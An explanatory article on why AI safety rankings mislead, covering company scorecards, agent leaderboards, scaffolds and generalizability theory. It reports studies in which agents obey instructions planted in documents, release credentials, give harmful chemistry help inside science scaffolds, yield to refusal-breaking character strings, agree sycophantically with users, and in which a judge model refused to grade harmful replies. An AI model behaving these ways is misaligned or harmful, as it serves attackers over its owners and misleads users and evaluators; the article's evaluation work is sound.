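# When Safety Rankings of AI Systems Mislead

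## What does a safety ranking claim about the systems in it?

A safety ranking puts AI models, the products that run on them, or the companies that make them in order from safer to less safe, usually by a single score. Most rankings start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a rule for scoring what an AI does in each. The rule tends to be simple. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% of them rely mainly or solely on a pass or fail rate. It is easy to sort systems by such a rate, but harder to interpret the resulting order, because rankings that look alike can concern quite different things.

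### Three kinds of ranking

A model leaderboard compares language models by their answers to prompts. In late 2024, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues), a project of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, tested 24 models on five benchmarks covering risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. One benchmark consisted of 100 plainly unsafe requests, and another was a multiple-choice test of social bias with more than 58,000 questions. The team marked the bias test with an answer key and used two language models to grade the replies on the other four. It then scaled every result from 0 to 1 and ranked the models by their unweighted mean across the five, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first. Newer models have since come out, but this format is still in use, and 68% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed test isolated, single-turn exchanges.

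Agent leaderboards compare AIs that act. A language model by itself only produces text, so to read files, send email or run commands it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and stopping rules. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 pairings of a model with a scaffold on 128 cases. In each case, the agent does a harmless job for its owner and encounters a document, message or web page in which an attacker has planted an instruction. The score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to make the agent misbehave that a judge counts as successful. Lower is safer, and the pairings ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, in up to five scaffolds each, on everyday errands such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. An agent passes a task only if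 it meets every correctness and safety check. GPT-6 Astra led with 62.5% of attempts passed, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9%.

A company scorecard grades organisations. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine AI companies on evidence that included benchmark results, published policies and a company survey. In its summary, the institute places ten of the 37 indicators under information sharing and four under governance and accountability, and no test of a model could settle those 14.

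### Model, system and company

Each of the three kinds of ranking rates something different: a model, a system or a company. The model is the trained network alone. A system is a model together with its scaffold, settings and safeguards, as someone would use it. A safeguard is a protection outside the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The company is the organisation that trains the model and decides when to release it and whether to publish what it found in testing.

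An evaluation of "an agent" evaluates the scaffold and the model working together, as Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out. Bai and colleagues call safety "a joint property of the model and the harness". One model can therefore belong to several systems that differ in safety. Open-weight models are the clearest example, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them without the developer's safeguards. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove once the weights are released. A test of the developer's own chat service then gives little information about a copy that someone else runs.

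"A is safer than B" can be a claim about two models, two systems or two companies, and the ranking can differ between these levels. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI came second on the company scorecard with 2.28, on a scale where an A grade is worth 4, and that DeepSeek received an F. *HarnessRisk* tested both companies' models in the same open-source scaffold, OpenClaw, and planted instructions succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 75.6% of runs and against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 54.0%. Both results can be true because OpenAI can publish more, test more and have better procedures than DeepSeek while one of its models, in one scaffold, follows planted instructions more often.

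A ranking misleads when readers take one number for all three claims, and publishers sometimes encourage this. The Future of Life Institute states on its page that the French company Mistral "scored dead last on safety". Someone choosing a chatbot could easily read that as a finding about how Mistral's models behave, although much of the grade concerns frameworks, disclosure and governance. eWeek warned in its report on the same grades that they do not certify how safely individual models perform in production. Kaiyom and colleagues similarly wrote that their own leaderboard cannot designate any model as safe, and that even the best performers very likely still show unsafe behaviour.

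Some studies are designed to separate claims about models from claims about products. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) tests seven models in OpenClaw and, separately, tests models in their makers' own scaffolds, such as Claude in Claude Code. Using the same scaffold for all seven brings the comparison closer to one between models. Testing in the makers' scaffolds compares products, which is what a buyer needs, but it cannot show how much of a product's lead is due to its model.

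### What the score is an estimate of

A set of 128 test cases is useful as a sample from which to infer something larger, such as how often an agent would obey planted instructions in ordinary office use. Statisticians use the term "estimand" for the real-world quantity that a score is meant to estimate. The score also depends on a judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as safe.

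Two people can agree on every test result and still rank systems differently because they want to estimate different quantities. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on mental health conversations with simulated American teenagers, including some about suicide attempts that had led to injury. In that category, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 tied on failure rate, with 12.5% of each system's replies falling below the "good" threshold. Yu and colleagues then estimated how many such conversations each product handles in a month (about 46,200 against 2,300) and weighted the shortcomings by severity. On that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol carried about 14 times the potential burden of harm, largely because far more teenagers use it. But its burden per conversation was lower, at about 0.34 units against 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5. The inputs are rough, and Yu and colleagues present the result as an illustration.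 A public health official would want the total and a parent would want the figure per conversation, and these two measures rank the products in opposite orders.

Two scores are commensurable if it makes sense to say which is higher and draw a conclusion from it. This is the case when they estimate the same quantity, the instruments behind them err in the same way, and the testing conditions match or the analyst has corrected for the mismatch. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out a closely related test for attack success rates.

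A judge that is too strict by the same amount with every system shifts all the scores but doesn't change their order. The order can be wrong when the judge's mistakes depend on which system it is grading. Kaiyom and colleagues found this problem when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, and they chose other judges instead. Claude often refused to grade harmful text, and it refused most where the answers were worst. It graded only 72.8% of one weak model's replies to a set of harmful requests, while GPT-4o graded them all. If the team had used Claude and dropped the ungraded replies, they would have removed many of the weak model's worst answers but almost none of a well-behaved model's.

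Test conditions can change the order of a ranking, because a harder test often lowers some systems' scores more than others. Statisticians call this an interaction. Kaiyom and colleagues gave nine models a set of harmful requests, first plain and then with an added string of characters that an algorithm had found to overcome refusals. On the plain requests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.898 and the small Llama 3 8B scored 0.727. With the added strings, they scored 0.602 and 0.630. GPT-4 Turbo lost its 17-point lead, although the final gap is small enough to be due to chance. If a leaderboard had tested one of these models with the strings and the other without, readers could not have worked out the right comparison from the two scores.

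### Random error and structural difference

Published rankings increasingly come with error bars, but these address only part of the problem.

Random error comes from chance in which cases the test includes and which answer the model gives on a particular run. More data reduces it predictably. If a system fails in a share *p* of cases and the test has *n* independent cases, the standard error of the measured failure rate is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For a true failure rate of 50%, that is 5 percentage points with 100 cases and half a point with 10,000.

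A structural difference is a difference in what the scores measure or how they measure it, and more data does not remove it. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems each give in to exactly half of all attacks. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from either system, but its mistakes are more often false alarms with one and misses with the other. The measured rates average 0.60 and 0.46. If a tester runs 100 attacks on each system and gets those averages, the 14-point gap has a 95% margin of about 14 points either way, so a cautious reader would not yet conclude that the systems differ. With 10,000 attacks on each, the margin shrinks to 1.4 points and the gap looks beyond doubt, even though the true gap is zero.

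*HarnessRisk* reports both kinds of variation in one table. Bai and colleagues ran every case three times for each pairing, and the attack success rate typically differed by 2 to 5 points between runs.

| Attack success rate (standard deviation over three runs) | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% (3.2) | 23.8% (2.4) | 12.6% (1.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% (3.7) | 65.4% (3.6) | 37.3% (2.1) |

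In OpenClaw the two models are 0.7 points apart, which is well within the noise, and more runs might show which is ahead there. But GLM-5.2's score differs by 42 points between OpenClaw and Nanobot, and more runs wouldn't remove that difference because the two scores describe different systems. Any answer to "how safe is GLM-5.2?" therefore has to specify the scaffold. The figures in brackets also understate the random variation, because all three runs used the same 128 cases and so don't show how much the scores would change if the researchers had written different ones.

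### Crash-test stars

Car safety ratings have a structural difference of this sort, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which issues them, tells the public about it. NHTSA crashes new vehicles and awards them one to five stars. In the frontal test, a vehicle hits a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour with instrumented dummies in the front seats. For each dummy, five stars mean a chance of serious injury below 10% and one star means above 40%, according to NHTSA's guide to the ratings.

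NHTSA allows frontal star ratings to be compared only between vehicles of the same class whose weights differ by no more than 250 pounds, which rules out comparing a 4,500-pound SUV with a 3,000-pound sedan. The test barrier stands in for an oncoming vehicle of the same weight as the one being tested, so the sedan's stars describe a collision with another sedan of its weight, and the SUV's stars describe a collision with another heavy SUV. Although the speed, dummies and injury scale are the same in both tests, the ratings estimate injury risk in different kinds of collision, and running more tests would not make them comparable.

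The side-impact test has no such restriction. A moving barrier of about 3,000 pounds strikes every vehicle at 38.5 miles per hour, and because the blow is the same for all of them, NHTSA lets buyers compare side ratings across classes. The overall score combines the frontal, side and rollover results. Because the overall score includes the frontal result, buyers can use it only to compare vehicles of the same class whose weights are within 250 pounds of each other.

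### Where a difference can hide

AI rankings rarely carry a rule like NHTSA's, so readers have to look for hidden differences themselves. The first to check is the scaffold. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* points out that two products on the same model can feel completely different because of their scaffolds. The second is the case mix, the share of each kind of case in the data. *HarnessSafe* (2026), another agent benchmark, puts an asterisk on any result from a system that could not run all 328 cases and warns against comparing that result directly with the rest.

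The scoring rule can also change a system's score without any change in its behaviour. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent that succeeds in 75% of single attempts has only a 42% chance of succeeding in all three of three attempts. The same arithmetic gives it about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three. A score may also measure something other than what its label suggests. In ShellBench's restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts picked the right venue, but only 220 passed, and 518 failed solely because the answer did not name the files it relied on. A low pass rate on that task is little evidence that a system is dangerous.

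Test settings with the same name can create different conditions for different models. Koc and colleagues ran most models at "low", "medium" and "high" effort, and they caution that these settings do not give different models equal amounts of reasoning. Averages also depend on how their parts are weighted. The plain mean in *HELM Safety* gives the 100 unsafe requests as much weight as the 58,000 questions on bias, which is one defensible choice among others. The evidence may also be uneven. Reviewers who grade companies from public documents and a voluntary survey have more evidence about companies that disclose more, so two firms with the same practices can get different grades.

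## Does an agent's safety rank belong to the model or to its scaffold?

Agent leaderboards usually list their entries by model name, as if a model would keep its rank in any product. In 2026 several research groups tested this by running the same models in different scaffolds. Some models kept their rank in every scaffold, while others swapped places by margins too large to be due to chance. The results depend heavily on whether the test involves answering questions or taking actions.

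### What a scaffold does to a model

Two scaffolds can treat the same model differently at several points. Suppose someone asks an agent to pay the invoices in her inbox.

The scaffold first assembles the text the model reads: standing instructions, the user's request, notes saved from earlier sessions and, once the model has asked for them, the emails. One scaffold may label an email as material from an outside sender, while another pastes it in straight after the user's words. The model must work out who is asking for what from this text alone.

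The scaffold also supplies the tools. The model requests an action in a set format, and the scaffold carries it out. An agent without a payment tool cannot pay a fraudulent invoice. Permissions matter too, because one scaffold may execute every request immediately while another requires the user to confirm each payment.

Scaffolds also differ in two ways on larger jobs. Some split a job into parts and send each part to a separate call of the model, which receives only that part. For example, a call that lists the amounts due may never receive the user's remark that one supplier is in dispute. Other scaffolds add a second call, with its own instructions, to criticise the first answer before it goes out.

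*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines a scaffold by six parts: acting components, tools, resources (such as files and records), a policy on who may use what, a policy on what information may pass between components, and a protocol for delegating and checking work. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark of agents in longer conversations, also includes persistence, meaning what the agent keeps from one step to the next.

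A scaffold can change what the model writes by supplying context, splitting up tasks or adding review. Its tools and permissions can also affect what happens next, even if the model writes the same thing. A system can therefore rise in a safety ranking because its scaffold blocks more actions, with no change in the model's behaviour.

### Four models in three scaffolds

*HarnessRisk*, from August 2026, gives the most direct comparison for agents that act. Bai and colleagues ran four models in each of three open-source scaffolds (OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot). They ran two more models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, only in OpenClaw, for a total of 14 pairings. Their 128 cases cover six stages of an agent's use: setting it up, adding extensions, running it day to day, saving things to memory, taking consequential actions such as payments, and cleaning up after an incident. In each case, the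 owner sends three messages in turn, and the agent encounters a planted instruction during the exchange. Every run starts from the same files and uses mock services. A judge model, GPT-5.4, decides from the record of each run whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

| Attack success rate (lower is safer) | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
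| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |

MiniMax M3 beats GLM-5.2 by 23.5 points on OpenClaw and by 9 on Hermes, but GLM-5.2 wins by 14 on Nanobot. Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal between OpenClaw and Nanobot. Even if only the 128 cases, and not the repeated runs, count as independent observations, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points on OpenClaw and 5 on the other two, so both leads are more than two standard errors. The lead on Hermes is less than two and might not persist with other cases.

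The rest of the order is steadier. Of the six possible pairs of models, four keep the same order in all three scaffolds. Kimi K2.6 is last in every scaffold, although on Hermes it trails DeepSeek-V4-Pro by only 0.2 points, which is a tie. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro change places only because of a 0.7-point gap on OpenClaw, which is also a tie, so only one pair clearly reverses. Someone choosing between MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.6 would reach the same answer using any of the three scaffolds, though the gap ranges from 28 to 51 points.

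To find out why GLM-5.2 did so much worse on OpenClaw, Bai and colleagues compared individual records. For example, the model released credentials on OpenClaw but rejected the corresponding request on Nanobot. They suspect that the scaffolds present the source and authority of a piece of text differently. They do not claim to have proved this, and their study could not have done so, because the scaffolds differ in instructions, tools and memory all at once. OpenClaw also ran at its lowest reasoning setting, while the other settings stayed at the providers' defaults. That setting, rather than OpenClaw's design, may account for some of its high rates.

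Failure to notice the danger does not seem to be the main explanation. On OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 explicitly flagged a security risk in 92.2% of runs, and the attack still succeeded in 54.7%. On Hermes it flagged one in only 61.9% of runs, yet the attack success rate was 23.8%. (The scaffolds expose different amounts of the model's reasoning, so the two flagging rates are not strictly comparable.)

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent failed before it could do harm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 97.6% of its owners' tasks on Hermes but only 80.0% on Nanobot, so part of its 28-point improvement may be due to incompetence. GLM-5.2 was safest on Nanobot and still completed 92.9% of tasks there, so incompetence can explain much less of its result.

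The judge is a smaller worry. It agreed with rule-based checks in 89.7% of 360 sampled runs. Its errors could explain the reversal between GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 only if it favoured one model in one scaffold and the other model in another.

### A larger experiment with a smaller average effect

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, reached a more reassuring result for two common kinds of scaffold. The study is preregistered, meaning that Gringras filed the main hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting the data. It covers six models in four configurations:

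- Direct: the bare model gets the question.
- ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning and simple tools for up to five rounds.
- Multi-agent: a second call of the same model criticises the first answer, looking for unsafe, biased, flattering or false content, and the first may then revise once.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a last call combines the answers.

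The questions come from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. The third combines XSTest and OR-Bench to check whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that sound alarming. The fourth tests for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe. Putting 2,617 questions to six models in four configurations each gives 62,808 answers. Gringras discarded 2,696 of them, mostly because a provider had served a different Gemini model for the sycophancy questions, and analysed the remaining 60,112.

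The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time without a scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences of less than 2 points as negligible, and ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold passed that test. Map-reduce lowered the rate of safe answers by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

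This is good evidence that not every scaffold disrupts a model's safety. But the scaffolds were modest. ReAct had a calculator, a scratchpad and a search function that covered only the question, and the model used none of them in about three quarters of the logged runs. There were no inboxes, files or payments, so there was nothing for permissions to restrict. A scaffold has far fewer ways to affect the answer to a multiple-choice question than to affect what an agent does with someone's credentials. That difference explains much of the gap between the small averages here and the swings of 16 to 42 points in *HarnessRisk*.

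### Why map-reduce lost seven points

Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and when the model split one into sub-questions under the map-reduce scaffold, it usually left out the lettered options. Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold and found options in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls that answered the sub-questions. The last call received the original question with its options, along with partial answers that had been written without them.

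Gringras tested how much this mattered by putting the options back into every sub-question for 200 of the bias and misconception questions and rerunning five models.

| Safe answers out of 200 | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
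| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, between 40% and 66% for the next three models, and none for Llama 4. It also changed the ranking. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 score about the same when they answer directly and when the options are restored, but DeepSeek V3.2 falls 21 points behind in the faulty version. A leaderboard that used the faulty version would have shown a large safety difference between the two models, when much of it came from how the scaffold passed on the question.

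Two other checks support this. Asking the models to reason at length, without splitting the task, changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, so extra reasoning was not the problem. In a small test of DeepSeek V3.2 on 50 bias questions, a LangChain map-reduce chain that included the full question in every call lost 4 points, while Gringras's own version lost 28.

The missing options do not account for everything. The repaired version also told the model to consider the options, so it changed the instructions as well as the content, and it covered only two of the four benchmarks. Dismissing the 7.3 points as an artefact would also be premature, because a company that ran its agents this way would get these answers. Ordinary requests have no lettered options to lose, but they have other details that splitting can drop.

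### The same question in two forms

Because of the lost options, Gringras ran a follow-up to test how much the form of a question matters by itself. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The follow-up was exploratory, although Gringras fixed the design before collecting the data.

| Safe or correct answers | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
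| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ (bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

On the three safety benchmarks, the models look about 5 to 20 points safer when they answer in their own words than when they pick from multiple-choice options. On MMLU, a knowledge test included for comparison, they do worse in their own words. Gringras acknowledges that these gaps combine the effect of the answer format with the effect of the scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. The MMLU result is evidence against the judge being lenient about everything, but it could still be lenient about sycophancy and strict about facts.

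The models' order also changed with the question format. In a follow-up with only 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple-choice form, while Opus 4.6 led by 75.0% to 60.0% in open-ended form. Gringras interprets this as format reordering the models, but the evidence is weak. On the main experiment's 500 sycophancy questions, which were also multiple-choice, Opus 4.6 led by 49.0% to 42.5%, so the choice of questions may have affected the order as much as the format did. It is safer to conclude that the difference between a model's scores in the two formats depends on the model, since it was 33 points for Opus 4.6 and 3 for GPT-5.2.

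Older figures from this project still circulate. Gringras gave the gap on the bias benchmark as 16.2 points in a February 2026 forum post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, but the October version of the paper reports 4.8.

### Opposite shifts behind a flat average

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce barely changed the average share of answers that resisted the user's opinion, which went from 33.8% to 34.2%. The shares for individual models changed more.

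| Safe answers | All benchmarks, direct | All benchmarks, map-reduce | Sycophancy, direct | Sycophancy, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 69.7% | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 66.5% | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 66.8% | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 55.1% | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | 67.9% | 11.0% | 29.8% |

Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and dropped from first to third. Llama 4 gained 18.8 points but stayed last. Gemini 3 Pro is missing because it has no valid sycophancy answers.

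Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. Each sycophancy question includes a description of the user, and a model can either include the user's politics, values and opinions in its sub-questions or leave them out. Opus 4.6 included them in 50.4% of cases and Llama 4 in 25.8%. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's view only 18.7% of the time when it included them, compared with 46.0% when it did not. For Llama 4, the figures were 12.4% and 35.8%. Llama 4 may therefore have improved because its sub-questions usually left out the opinion it would otherwise have agreed with. This analysis was not preregistered and relies on automatic word matching. DeepSeek V3.2 also fits this explanation poorly, since it included the opinions most often, in 58.0% of cases, but lost only 4.2 points.

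Averages over benchmarks hide shifts in the same way. The multi-agent scaffold changed the overall score by −0.8 points, which counted as negligible, but the changes by benchmark were −7.6 points on bias, +4.1 on misconceptions, +2.1 on sycophancy and −0.5 on refusals. The overall score weights each benchmark by its number of answers, so a different mix of questions would have given a different total. With the weights used, the four changes contribute −2.38, +1.33, +0.34 and −0.09 points, which sum to −0.8.

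The loss on the bias benchmark shows how a review step can make a system answer "unknown" too often. The passage answers some BBQ questions but not others, and when it doesn't, the safe reply is to say so. Adding a critic to look for bias raised accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 96.8% to 98.6% but lowered it on the answerable ones from 84.9% to 67.9%. It is debatable whether this makes the system less safe, since wrongly answering "unknown" is mostly a failure to be useful. The wording of the review matters more than the number of steps. Gringras ran three versions of a four-call chain that differed only in their instructions. The mildest version changed accuracy on the bias questions by less than 4 points for every model, while the version with the strongest instructions about bias lowered it by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22 points for Mistral Large 2.

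### How scaffolds can explain 0.5% of the variation and still matter

Gringras also calculated that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation among the 60,112 answers, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. The small figure for scaffolds does not by itself show that they can be ignored.

But a 7-point loss in safety comes to only about 0.5% of the variance here, because each answer is either safe or unsafe. With about 73.7% of answers safe overall, the variance of a single answer is 0.737 × 0.263, or about 0.194. The average safety rates of the four configurations (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a variance of about 0.00086, which is 0.4% of 0.194 and close to the published 0.5%. More than three quarters of the variation is between answers that the same model gave in the same scaffold on the same benchmark. That much variation would dwarf almost any effect a safety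 engineer cares about, and even the choice of model explains only 1.5%.

The 0.5% also covers only the average effect of each scaffold across all models and benchmarks. When Opus 4.6 falls by 17 points and Llama 4 rises by 19, the two shifts nearly cancel in that average. The calculation counts them separately, as interactions.

If every model runs in the same scaffold and that scaffold lowers each score by 7 points, the ranking stays the same. A benchmark that is equally hard for every model doesn't change the ranking either, so most of the 15.1% attributed to the benchmark has no effect on the order. The order can change through the interactions of model with benchmark (1.9%), model with scaffold (0.5%), and all three together (about 0.8%). These add up to about 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for the model itself. In this experiment, the choice of benchmark changed the order more than the choice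 of scaffold did. When the entries on a leaderboard run in different scaffolds, the scaffold's average effect also matters, and a model can score 7 points lower because it ran in map-reduce.

Gringras estimated how well the overall order would hold up with other scaffolds and benchmarks, using a reliability coefficient that runs from 0 (the order would not persist at all) to 1 (it would persist completely). For the five models with complete data, the coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The February post had given it as 0.000, and the October data still produce that value if the discarded answers are included. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises it to 0.58. Gringras concludes that nobody should base a decision to release a model on a single composite score of this kind, and that seems right. But an interval this wide is mostly a sign that five models are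 too few to settle the matter, and it doesn't show that the order is worthless. Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score of the five in all four configurations, though under map-reduce it led Llama 4 by less than 2 points. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6 and says that a team using a different model should repeat the work.

### Science agents and the makers' own scaffolds

The largest shifts between a bare model and the same model in a scaffold come from specialised agents. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, gave 50 requests for harmful chemistry to four GPT models, both bare and in five scaffolds built for scientific work. In a test that adapts to the system's replies, GPT-5.5 gave harmful help on 2% of the requests when bare and on 38% to 60% in the scaffolds. The bare GPT-5.2 did so on 56%. A ranking of the bare models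 would put GPT-5.5 ahead of GPT-5.2 by 54 points. In four of the scaffolds that lead shrinks to between 8 and 20 points, and in the fifth, CACTUS, GPT-5.5 does worse than GPT-5.2, at 60% against 36%.

Neither the external tools nor memory seems to be responsible for the rise. When Lee and colleagues switched off the external tools in one scaffold, STELLA, the rate for GPT-5.5 went from 54% to 52%. Without memory, it was 56%. The scaffold's instructions or its repeated calls to the model could still explain the rise, but nobody has yet separated their effects. The adaptive test ran only once per system, and GPT-5.5 judged its own answers as well as the others', so the exact figures need replicating. But either problem is unlikely to account for a rise from 2% to at least 38% in every scaffold.

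Scaffolds do not always make a model less safe, and a scaffold's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another. When Lee and colleagues made the requests plainly, with three attempts at each, the DrugAgent scaffold raised GPT-5.2's rate from 2% to 72% but left the newer GPT-6-Luna's at 4%. Another scaffold, STELLA, left GPT-5.2's rate at 2%.

Liu and colleagues tested agents on 210 office-style tasks and scored from 0 to 1 how well they kept to the tools, files and information they were allowed to use. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 scored 0.53, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.38 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.34. GPT-5.4 fell from first to last when each model ran in its maker's own scaffold. It scored 0.34 in OpenAI's Codex, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.53 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.43 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The two Claude models, which shared a scaffold both times, kept their order. Liu and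 colleagues report that GPT-5.4 took many more actions in Codex, and that violations accumulate as agents do more. GPT-5.4 also finished more of its work in Codex, with a completion score of 0.76 compared with 0.66 in OpenClaw.

The scaffold may matter most for models near the top of a leaderboard. On coding tasks, *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026) found that weaker models did harm in every scaffold they ran in, while stronger models often did harm on a task in one scaffold but not in another. The *HarnessRisk* figures only partly fit this pattern. GLM-5.2, the safest model on Nanobot, varied by 42 points between scaffolds, but MiniMax M3, which had the lowest average rate, varied by 16, less than the 26 points for last-placed Kimi K2.6.

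Leaderboards can address this by naming the scaffold in each entry. *HarnessSafe* does so in two experiments: one compares seven complete systems, and the other ranks models by changing only the model inside Claude Code. Its designers chose Claude Code because it works with many different models, but that doesn't guarantee that the models would rank in the same order in the scaffold a given customer uses.

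## How much of a leaderboard's order comes from the models themselves?

A leaderboard that names the scaffold in each entry shows readers which systems it compares, but not how much of the order would remain if the same models ran in other scaffolds. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement, is a statistical method for answering this kind of question. A pupil's mark for an essay depends on the pupil, the topic and the examiner, and a school that wants to rank its pupils needs to know how much each contributes. With AI agents, the model corresponds to the pupil, the task to the topic and the scaffold to the examiner.

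### Splitting a score into its parts

The analyst first decides whether to rank models or pairings of a model with a scaffold. A developer choosing a model to build on wants a ranking of models, whatever scaffold they run in, while a company buying a finished agent wants a ranking of pairings. If a model does unusually well in one scaffold, that advantage is signal for the company, which gets it with the product, but error for the developer, who will use a different scaffold. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) says that what counts as "true" or "error" variance depends "on the decision being made".

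The analyst then splits the variation in scores into parts. Some of it comes from certain models being better overall, some from certain tasks being easier, and some from certain scaffolds helping every model. The rest comes from chance and from interactions, such as a model that suits one scaffold better than another.

Suppose model A scores 80 and model B scores 70 in one scaffold. If a second scaffold lowers both scores by 15 points, A still leads, 65 to 55. If it instead lowers A's score by 15 points and B's by only 3, B leads, 67 to 65. The average loss of 9 points doesn't affect the order. The interaction between model and scaffold reverses it, because A loses 6 points more than the average and B loses 6 fewer.

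For a leaderboard that runs every model on the same *t* tasks in the same *s* scaffolds, the reliability of the model order is:

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/*t* + V(model × scaffold)/*s* + V(rest)/(*t* × *s*)]

V stands for variance, and "rest" covers chance and any three-way interaction of model, task and scaffold. The average effects of tasks and scaffolds do not appear because they cancel when every model is tested on the same tasks with the same scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that contain *t*.

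For example, suppose V(model) and V(model × scaffold) are both 1, and there are so many tasks that the other two error terms are effectively zero. If all the models run in one scaffold, reliability is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and adding more tasks won't raise it. Averaging each model over four scaffolds gives 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, and reaching 0.9 takes nine scaffolds. If the effects are normally distributed, a leaderboard with a reliability of 0.5 puts a randomly chosen pair of models in the right order about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a reliability of 0.8, it does so about 85% of the time.

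### Reliable for systems, less so for models

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 22 agent benchmarks. Nine of them come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), an independent testing project at Princeton University. The HAL data cover 29,923 attempts at tasks by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, with each reasoning setting of a model counted as a separate model. The other 13 benchmarks come from a collection called the Harbor Index. They have too few tasks each for most of the analysis, so the figures for individual benchmarks all come from HAL. Five of the nine show the range:

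| Reliability of the order | Pairings of model and scaffold | Models | Models, with endless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (rerunning a paper's code) | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| GAIA (research with several tools) | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using live websites) | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

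Across all nine, the same test results give a coefficient of 0.935 to 0.994 for pairings and 0.148 to 0.841 for models. For pairings, differences between scaffolds count as signal, and only the choice of tasks adds error. With enough tasks, that coefficient approaches 1 even if all the models are equally good, as long as the scaffolds differ. So a value of 0.99 for pairings isn't evidence that the better model came first.

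Adding more tasks to τ-bench Airline would make its ranking of models only slightly more reliable. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the ranking's reliability by at most 0.097.

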